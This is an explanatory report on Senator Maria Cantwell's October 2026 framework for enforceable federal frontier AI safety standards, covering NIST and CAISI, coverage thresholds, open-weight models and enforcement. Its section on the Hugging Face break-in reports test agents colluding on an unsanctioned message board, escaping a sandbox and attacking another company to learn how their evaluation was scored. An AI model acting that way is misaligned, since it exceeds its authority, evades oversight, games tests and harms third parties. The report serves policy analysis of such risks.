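# Senator Cantwell's October 2026 proposal for mandatory safety standards for frontier AI

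## What did Senator Cantwell propose in October 2026?

On October 7, 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, published six principles for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Cantwell leads the minority party on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees AI and which she used to chair. Her main demand is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department, write safety standards that the government can enforce. A developer could not release a model covered by the standards until an independent auditor had confirmed that the model meets them.

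The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the press release that announced the framework, lists the six principles. In shortened form they are:

1. Enforceable federal safety standards for developing and deploying frontier AI.
2. Continuous testing, review and auditing to verify that developers meet the standards.
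3. Transparency and accountability, through disclosure, oversight and consequences.
4. Partnerships between government and industry for the public good.
5. Protection for children, support for workers, and human oversight of AI in consequential uses.
6. International cooperation, under US leadership, on common safety and security standards.

The first three form a procedure. NIST, working with other federal agencies, would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, which for Cantwell includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Someone would then have to decide which models are subject to the standards, or "covered" in the framework's terms. Government testers and outside experts would test those models continually. An auditor independent of the developer would compare each model and its safeguards with the standards, and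 only then could the developer release the model.

In addition to the testing, developers would have to tell the public about their models' potential risks and what they are doing to reduce them, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). They would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

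The remaining principles go beyond model safety to cover joint work by government and industry on "defensive AI" against AI-powered cyberattacks, children's use of AI products, money for worker training, the use of AI in "consequential decisions", and the US role in setting international standards. Cantwell has also appealed directly to the president on international standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, she and 16 colleagues urge a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models.

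Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, described the standards as "mandatory". Cantwell herself called them "enforceable", which is a slightly stronger commitment, because a rule can be mandatory even when no agency has the power to punish a breach.

### Frontier AI, NIST and CAISI

"Frontier AI" is a relative term. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, including writing software, answering questions about chemistry, and acting as an agent that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under this definition, a model can leave the frontier because other companies have released better ones, even though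 it has not changed and is no less dangerous. A statute would therefore need a more fixed test of which models it covers.

NIST does measurement work and publishes technical standards, but it has no general power to fine a company or keep a product off the market. Companies follow its standards because customers expect it, or because a contract, a statute or another agency's rule requires it. So when Cantwell asks for enforceable NIST standards, she is asking Congress to give legal force to standards that would otherwise be advisory.

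The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office within NIST that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety toward innovation and competitiveness. The office stayed in NIST and kept testing models.

### A framework without legislative text

Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, so senators cannot vote on it or amend it, and it places no duty on any company. A bill is the text of a proposed law. It defines its terms, gives named agencies specific powers, creates duties and usually penalties, and sets the dates they take effect. It becomes law if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

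When Senator Cantwell published the proposal, its legislative form was still undecided. An anonymous Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that the principles could develop into more than one bill and that the legislation was intended to be bipartisan. Asked about enforcement, the aide said the mechanism would have to be worked out as the senator's office turned the framework into a bill and brought in partners, and that it could include civil or criminal penalties depending on the violation. This is a rather large gap in a plan whose first principle is enforceability, but such gaps are normal at this early stage. A senator who wants co-sponsors from the other party has reason to talk to them before settling on penalties.

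Some advocates of regulation have grown impatient with statements of principle. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that most of the "litany" of proposals for frontier AI take this form, and argues that principles are necessary but "alone seldom make for useful legislative text". For example, a legislator who wants to require an independent audit of covered models before release has to decide who may act as an auditor, who pays, what the auditor gets to see, how long the audit may take, and what happens when the auditor and the developer disagree. People who agree on the principle could answer these questions very differently.

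The word "principle" has a second meaning in the literature on regulation. Schuett and colleagues discuss principles as one way to write a binding requirement. A regulator can require developers to meet a broad goal, such as securing their models against theft, or to follow a specific rule, such as reaching a set score on a particular test. Either would be legally binding, whereas Cantwell's principles describe what she thinks future law should contain. Her first principle leans toward specific rules, since she wants the standards to be clear and measurable, but NIST would supply the specifics later.

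The Senate Commerce Committee release presents the principles as a guide for "legislative and executive actions". An administration that liked them could act on some of them without a new statute, for instance by directing NIST to start drafting. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary standards and self-regulation, so executive action on the principles is mostly theoretical for now.

Cantwell's own position may matter more, because a committee chair, unlike a ranking member, largely decides which bills the committee takes up. Roll Call observed in October that the framework could set the tone for her return as chair if Democrats won the Senate in the midterm elections. By December 4, Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described the Democrats as the party retaking Congress the following year.

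### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Cantwell's earlier legislation would require much less of developers. She and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024 and reintroduced it as S. 3952 on February 26, 2026 (Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, joined them as sponsors.

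At its core, the bill would establish CAISI in statute, which matters because a department can rename, shrink or close an office that no statute requires. CAISI would work with companies and other agencies on voluntary guidelines and standards, and would develop benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards for AI systems. NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy would set up testbeds with the private sector where companies could examine what their systems can and cannot do. The rest of the bill promotes research through prize competitions, public datasets for scientific work, and a coalition of allied countries on AI standards.

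The reintroduced bill attracted an unusually wide set of supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* includes endorsements from the technology trade groups TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the Software & Information Industry Association, and from advocacy groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the bill gets the federal role in AI policy "exactly right". These endorsements probably don't indicate support for the mandatory standards Cantwell proposed in October, since a trade group can easily back a bill that makes all of CAISI's standards voluntary.

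Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association endorsed a bill that would have CAISI write voluntary guidance. He wrote that NIST lacks the resources of its peers, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the staff and funding. That shortage would be more serious under the October plan if NIST had to write standards that determine whether a company may release its main product.

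The October framework keeps much of the February bill. NIST would still write the standards, government and industry would still work together, and the United States would still seek its allies' cooperation. In that sense, the committee's statement that Cantwell had promoted many of the principles for years is fair. The main change is that developers would have to follow CAISI standards, which were voluntary under the February bill, before releasing a model.

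### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that Cantwell pointed to happened between those two dates. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from outside systems. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were more interested in learning how the evaluation was scored than in stealing the answer keys.

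Investigators could say something about motive because the agents left a long written record. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, recounts that they exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning step by step. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that agents broke out of their containers and hacked external systems to cheat on their tests. METR's finding is a bit narrower. No person had told the agents to attack another company.

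The July break-in turned one hypothetical danger in the debate about standards into a documented one. Researchers use "loss of control" for a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and the operators cannot readily stop or correct it. The break-in plainly meets the first half of that definition. It also involved a great many agents acting together, which a test of a single agent could easily miss. Cantwell's list of catastrophic risks includes autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments, which closely resembles what happened in July.

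The audit before release, the demand that drew most of the attention, would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face that did much to prompt it. The agents attacked during a test, and an audit of a finished model comes too late to prevent harm done while the developer is still testing it. To reach a case like this one, the standards would have to govern how companies run their experiments, including how strong the sandbox must be, who watches it, and how fast someone can shut the agents down. Cantwell's first principle leaves room for such rules because it covers "development" as well as "deployment".

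### The hearing on AI and telecommunications

The week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. Cantwell argued there that the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models. The committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records the exchange. She told the committee that one of OpenAI's advanced models had broken out of its sandbox and mounted a complex cyberattack, and she warned that AI can also help design toxins and new pathogens.

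Cantwell opposed self-certification, in which a developer tests its own model and declares it fit. She said some people were proposing this and arguing that "we just have to go fast". She objected mainly because the people who know most about biological and nuclear weapons often work for the government, some of them at the National Laboratories, which the Department of Energy funds. A company needs those people to examine its model to find out whether it would help someone build such a weapon.

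The witness she questioned, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, agreed and went further, calling for the government to harden critical infrastructure, test models before deployment to learn which threats are coming, and study the supply chain behind each threat separately. Ramzanali argued that voluntary self-certification does not match the scale of the problem, and that the country does not accept paperwork as the answer to massive safety and national security concerns in any other field.

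That last claim is too strong. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no government inspector approves a new model before it goes on sale. The standards are still mandatory, and the regulator can test cars afterwards and order a recall. A law can therefore make standards mandatory and still let companies certify themselves. Cantwell's October framework rejects both voluntary standards and self-certification. Judging from the car example alone, I think enforceable standards are easier to justify than an outside audit before every release, which needs its own argument. Cantwell's argument about scarce expertise is a reasonable start, at least for weapons.

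By October, Cantwell had also loosened her position somewhat on who should do the testing. At the hearing, she wanted federal agencies to take the lead, but in the framework they share the work with outside experts. The committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may require national security expertise, while an outside organisation might do well at testing whether agents deceive their operators and escape their test environments.

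### Why the framework came in October

By the end of the summer, AI risk had become a mainstream political subject. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the change to a series of incidents and stark warnings from AI researchers, which made the once abstract risk of self-improving AI central to public debate. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety fears, and according to Thompson, the news led dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere to call for new rules. Other worries on Nguyen's list for the same ten weeks include growing public resistance to data centers and an AI-powered cyber capability that could have affected a billion people.

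Parts of the industry had also changed their position. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support helped Cantwell's case for binding rules because it weakened the usual objection that outsiders want to impose regulation on an unwilling industry. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) describes her proposal as a bet on the fast-moving technology, the public's growing anxiety and the calls from within the industry.

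Events the week before were the immediate prompt for Cantwell's proposal. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The same day, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on frontier AI, which Londono (2026) welcomed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation. Cantwell, who had no part in negotiating the bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was preparing, published her own framework on October 7.

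## Which AI models and which dangers would the standards cover?

Cantwell wants the standards to apply to AI systems "that could cause catastrophic harm". She lists the dangers, but her principle on standards includes no test for which systems could cause them. It also does not define "covered model", the term that determines who needs an audit before release. Congress or NIST would have to fill both gaps, and the definitions in state laws and House bills give a fair idea of the choices.

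In the Senate Commerce Committee release, Cantwell asks NIST for standards that are "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based". A standard is measurable if an auditor can check by observation whether a developer has met it. For example, an auditor can check whether a sandbox blocks all traffic to the open internet, but would have to guess whether security is "adequate". Dangers are much harder to measure than safeguards. "Risk-based" means that a developer's duties grow with the danger its model poses.

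Transparency would be a change from recent federal practice. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House had no plans to publish its own framework for vetting frontier models, and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret standard is strict or whether the government applies it evenly.

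### The dangers on Cantwell's list

The first danger is AI-enabled cyberattacks. A model can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, either for a human attacker or on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Defenders want the same ability so they can find and repair flaws. A sensible standard would therefore probably set who may use such a model and under what safeguards, rather than try to remove the ability.

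The next category is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, where the worry is that a model helps someone make or release a weapon. It is hard to decide what counts as help. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, counts only assistance that is "not publicly available". It also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Cantwell's principle has no such exception, so the standards might cover a model that explains a page of a chemistry textbook. But an exception could let a developer argue that its model only repeated public facts, even if the model had selected them from the scientific literature and arranged them into a working plan.

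After loss of human control, Cantwell next lists "automated improvement", in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. If people stop checking the steps, a fault in one model could pass to the next, and new abilities could appear faster than anyone tests for them. The last danger on her list is autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments, as OpenAI's did in July.

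The proposal is unusual in covering automated self-improvement and escape from testing. CSIS found that every American state bill it studied covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control. Self-improvement is not among these commonly covered dangers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that appeared around the start of December, as the first bill to address self-improvement directly.

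Containment was also late to reach bill text. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill the same week that news of the July break-in came out, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the incident when she endorsed the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still asking for containment language in the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

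Cantwell's list includes both disasters, such as a nuclear attack, and events that might lead to one, such as an agent breaking out of a sandbox and reading another company's files. The breakout may hurt nobody, but it shows that the developer's controls don't work. It makes sense to include such warning events because a regulator can act on them before anyone dies. But a definition of catastrophe that counts only deaths and financial losses would leave most of them out, so a bill based on Cantwell's list would need separate wording for them. The FRONTIER Act does this with the term "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the damage.

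The list is still narrower than the European Union's. According to CSIS, the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and it counts disrupted infrastructure and environmental damage as serious harm. Cantwell deals with children, workers and consequential decisions under a principle separate from the standards on catastrophic risk.

### Safeguards in proportion to the danger

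Cantwell asks for "proportionate safeguards", with heightened review for systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" or can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls. This implies at least two tiers of covered models. Every covered model would already need an independent audit before release, so heightened review would have to involve more, perhaps on-site inspectors or tests during training as well as after it.

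If heightened review depends on whether a model exhibits a capability, a developer that tests less will find fewer reasons for review, because capabilities usually show up in tests. NIST could remove the incentive to test less by setting a minimum set of tests for every covered model. The self-improvement trigger is vaguer. It could be read to cover a coding assistant that contributes a little to its own successor by saving its developer's engineers an hour a day, though Cantwell presumably doesn't mean that. Her separate demand for incident reports depends on whether a model improves itself without human instruction, according to Roll Call. A model could do that without bypassing any safety control, so a bill would have to say whether the criterion is the lack of human instruction or the bypassing of a safety control.

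*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, shows what a full scale might look like. Federal agencies would sort AI into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and the agencies would have six months to publish the scale. The analogy is helpful but imperfect. A biosafety level depends largely on which organism a laboratory handles, and biologists know a lot about most of those organisms, but the developer of a new AI model may not learn what it can do until it has been in use for months.

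### How much harm is catastrophic?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as loss of property.

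Current state bills set similar thresholds, which CSIS puts at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The state laws also count serious injuries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The single-incident condition can determine whether harm counts as catastrophic. If a criminal group used a model to shut down the computers of ten hospitals, one a week, and six patients at each were seriously injured, the total would be 60 people. No single attack would exceed the 50-person threshold, so the harm would be catastrophic only if a court treated the campaign as one incident. The condition comes from the state laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, released in June, left it out. AI agents can repeat the same small attack thousands of times at little cost, so there is a reasonable case for adding up related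 harms.

Setting numbers also leaves open how likely the harm must be. Cantwell's phrase is "could cause", and almost any general-purpose model could contribute to a disaster if even a tiny chance counts. "Foreseeable and material" at least excludes far-fetched cases. If NIST wrote standards from Cantwell's wording alone, it would have to choose the minimum probability itself, which is a political choice as much as a technical one.

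### Thresholds of computing power

American lawmakers have mostly decided which models to cover by how much computing power, or "compute", was used to train them. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum reports that all of these laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computational operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to reach that number.

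| Law or bill | Models covered | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training compute cost more than $100 million | Only the legislature |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Training used more than 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The same, with later fine-tuning included in the count | The Commerce Department, upward only |
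| EU AI Act | A lower compute threshold, plus smaller models that regulators designate | Regulators, by designating a model |

Compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts and can document the figure, and because nobody has to agree on what the model can do. A high threshold also spares small companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out when it considered SB 1047 that the bill reached only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and that only later legislation could change the definition.

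Most of these laws also test the developer's size. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's later *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) reports that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For the top tier, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded laboratory that spends $2 billion on AI over three years but has only $60 million in revenue would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's law. The federal test seems better here because the danger comes from the model, not its sales.

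OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues for a narrow scope, so that rules address the gravest risks without creating unnecessary barriers for start-ups and researchers. That is fair as long as small developers can't build dangerous models.

### A cheap and capable model

Suppose a start-up trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the usual threshold. It reduces the computation needed by choosing its data well and by training on answers written by a much larger model, a technique called distillation. The resulting model is as capable as one from two years earlier that took 4 × 10^26 operations, including at helping someone plan the production of a dangerous virus.

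Of the two models, only the older one is a frontier model under the state laws and the federal bill. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but it has no provision for the compute that went into the larger model whose answers the start-up used. The start-up would therefore have no duty to assess the risk, while a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a badly designed and fairly harmless model would be covered.

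A capability threshold would instead cover models based on what they can do, for instance any model that gives a person without training in biology substantial help toward making a pathogen. It would cover the start-up's model, but only if somebody tested the model first, so the law would have to require developers to test their models to find out whether it applies to them. That is a small burden for a company with thousands of employees, but it would be absurd for the thousands of people who adapt existing models for narrow purposes.

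The problem grows as developers find more efficient ways to train models, and even modest yearly gains would weaken a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 4 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 after two years, and developers could then train a model with that ability without exceeding the threshold.

Cantwell asks for regular updates to the standards "as AI evolves", which would help only if the updates could move the thresholds for coverage in the right direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to consider efficiency gains when it sets the thresholds, but allows it only to raise them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the power in the same way. This looks like a mistake or a concession to industry, because better algorithms let developers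 train dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. California also gave up some flexibility when lawmakers struck the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer subject to SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly acknowledged in the findings of a frontier AI bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation.

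A mixed test is the most promising solution. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define frontier models by a combination of compute, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue and research spending. Europe's approach of letting regulators designate smaller models has a similar effect. Congress could presume that the standards cover every model above a compute threshold, and let CAISI add any model below it that scores as well on broad benchmarks as models already known to be dangerous. Such benchmarks are cheap to run, so most small developers would face only a quick check. This would also fit Cantwell's wording, since "could cause catastrophic harm" describes what a system can do rather than what it cost.

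### Open-source models

Cantwell wants specialized standards for open-source models, both to reduce catastrophic misuse and to give developers the clear guidance they need for the United States to lead in open-source AI. "Open-source" here mostly means that a developer publishes the model's weights, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as the statistical parameters that drive a model's core behavior. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it.

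A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious requests, block accounts, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies people have saved and shared, even if it deletes the original file. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. SB 1047 allowed for this loss of control by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

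For an open model, the check before release is the developer's last chance to prevent harm, because nobody can take the model back once it is out. Continuous testing after release would still let testers warn the likely targets of any new danger they find.

A special standard could reflect this in several ways. NIST could require the developer to attack its own safeguards before release, by fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests and then testing what it can do. It could ask the developer to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to bring out later. It could also have the developer first offer the model through its own servers for some months, to see how people misuse it while the developer can still withdraw it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release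 advanced models openly, and proposes tiered release, with the degree of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by allowing the release of a model's weights to count as a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even though the model itself has not changed.

The main objection is that such rules would burden developers of open models the most. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open models encourage competition and innovation by giving people free access to technology that is often expensive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes a "regulatory cliff". Many jurisdictions exempt models that cost little or use little compute, but the developer of an open model that passes the threshold faces uncertain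 liability, with no clear path to compliance. The article adds that courts and agencies might look to industry customs that come mainly from closed-source companies, such as monitoring users, for which open developers have no equivalent.

Part of this objection supports Cantwell's plan. If developers suffer because nobody can tell them what reasonable care means, a published standard with a definite test would help them. Most open models are also far from able to help with a weapon of mass destruction, so a capability threshold would not cover them.

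The reply is weaker for the few open models that are that capable. If NIST required safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and no developer knew how to build them, the standard would amount to a ban on publishing those weights. Such a ban may be right for a model that would help a novice start an epidemic, but Congress should then defend it as a ban rather than present it as guidance. The ban's benefit would also depend on what people can already download. If a foreign developer has published weights with the same dangerous ability, holding back an American model adds very little protection, so a sensible standard would measure the danger a release adds to what is already available.

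## Who would write the standards?

Cantwell's framework would have "federal experts at NIST" write the standards, working with other agencies. *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, an October 13 release from the Senate Commerce Committee, gives a better idea of how she would divide the work. It announces a letter in which she and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, ask the White House to have NIST speed up its standards for advanced AI. They also want the Department of Energy and its National Laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks.

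Under current law, any standards NIST wrote would be advisory. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised in September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices. NIST's best-known product in the field, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary, so a company can adopt the parts that suit it and ignore the rest.

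### How a NIST document becomes binding

A statute, another agency's rule or a government contract can each give a NIST document legal force.

Congress has long used statutes to make NIST standards binding on federal agencies. NIST drafts a Federal Information Processing Standard, for instance on encryption, and invites the public to comment. The Secretary of Commerce then approves it, and federal law requires agencies to follow it, except in national security systems. A private company, such as a bank, can encrypt its data differently unless a contract or another rule forbids it. Cantwell's standards would have to bind private developers, so Congress would need to forbid them from releasing a covered model until it meets the NIST standards in force, and name an agency to enforce the ban.

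A regulator can make a NIST standard binding on private parties by citing it in a rule, which is called adopting it "by reference". The Drug Enforcement Administration did this in 2010, when it allowed doctors to prescribe controlled drugs electronically. Its rule cites NIST standards on checking a prescriber's identity and on encryption, so doctors and software companies have to meet those standards even though NIST has no authority over them.

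The regulator must already have authority over the activity, though, and no federal agency has general authority over the safety of AI models. A federal rule also adopts one particular edition of a standard, so if NIST revised an AI standard, the old edition would stay in force until the regulator amended its rule, which can easily take a year. Since Cantwell wants regular updates, a bill should probably let new editions take effect automatically after public comment and a fixed delay.

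Procurement is the quickest route. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's security requirements, and a contractor that refuses can't get the work. The president could probably put similar terms into contracts for AI models without waiting for Congress. But a developer could avoid the terms by giving up its government sales, and they might cover only the version the government buys.

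Guidelines that are voluntary under federal law can also become mandatory in some states. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, a federal commission adopts voting machine guidelines with technical help from NIST. Federal law doesn't require states to use machines that meet them, but some states require it in their own laws, and manufacturers have to comply to sell there. The same could happen to voluntary AI standards like those in Cantwell's February bill, unless Congress stopped states from adopting them.

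### Which agency could enforce them?

Cantwell has left open who would enforce the standards, but the Commerce Department is the most likely candidate. It includes NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and can therefore restrict a private company's product.

On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and reported it to administration officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explanation. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently.

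This is a good argument for written standards. The government was able to block the model, but it had not published a test that Anthropic could have passed beforehand.

Other agencies have narrower powers. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could sue a developer that falsely claimed to meet a NIST standard, but it would have a harder case against one that openly ignored the standard. The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of Commerce in charge of its rules and let the Attorney General and participating states collect the penalties, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

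Congress could also give NIST the power to penalise companies, but they are probably more willing to tell NIST about weaknesses in their products because it lacks that power. If NIST wrote the standards and another part of the Commerce Department enforced them, NIST would keep some of that trust, but not all of it, because developers would know that the two offices could share files.

### CAISI's budget and staff

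Within NIST, CAISI would probably do much of the work. The administration has renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most bills and proposals still call it CAISI.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. Sexton gives $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British government spends on its equivalent. NIST (2026) put the figure at $11.0 million in budget slides from June. The lower numbers are more credible, because a congressional budget statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, which allowed NIST to spend less.

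If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. They would have to write standards for cyberattacks, four kinds of weapons, loss of control and self-improvement, while also testing each new model.

The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million, according to the NIST slides. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House bill would provide slightly less, $725 million, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats report. These cuts could affect CAISI, which can borrow experts such as cryptographers from the rest of NIST. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which seems much closer to the scale of Cantwell's plan. The America First Policy Institute and an early draft of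 Obernolte and Trahan's legislation proposed the same sum.

CAISI also lacks a permanent director. In April the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

It has become less clear who directs the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others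 think that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true, but the critics' worry is more serious for an office that writes binding standards, because a company whose release was delayed would have reason to suspect favouritism.

CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely individual models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. On November 24 it did invite comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance when a novice attempts laboratory work that would normally require training. A standard on biological weapons would need an agreed way to measure uplift, so the draft is useful groundwork for Cantwell's plan. But it doesn't replace the missing test results, which would let outsiders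 see how the center applies its methods.

### Testing agreements and classified knowledge

CAISI has access to the main developers' models. *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. Through this testing, CAISI's staff can learn what the models do and which tests are informative, which is experience few other public bodies have. But the agreements are voluntary, and as Sexton points out, a developer can leave at any time. A company that expected a bad result would have the most reason to do so.

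To write weapons standards, CAISI would need the experts from elsewhere in government whom Cantwell mentioned at the hearing. Some of the National Laboratories design nuclear weapons, and intelligence agencies know which groups are trying to obtain weapons and what they lack. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in defending against such weapons, or its secure computing environments. That acknowledgment from a developer supports Cantwell's decision to have NIST coordinate with other agencies.

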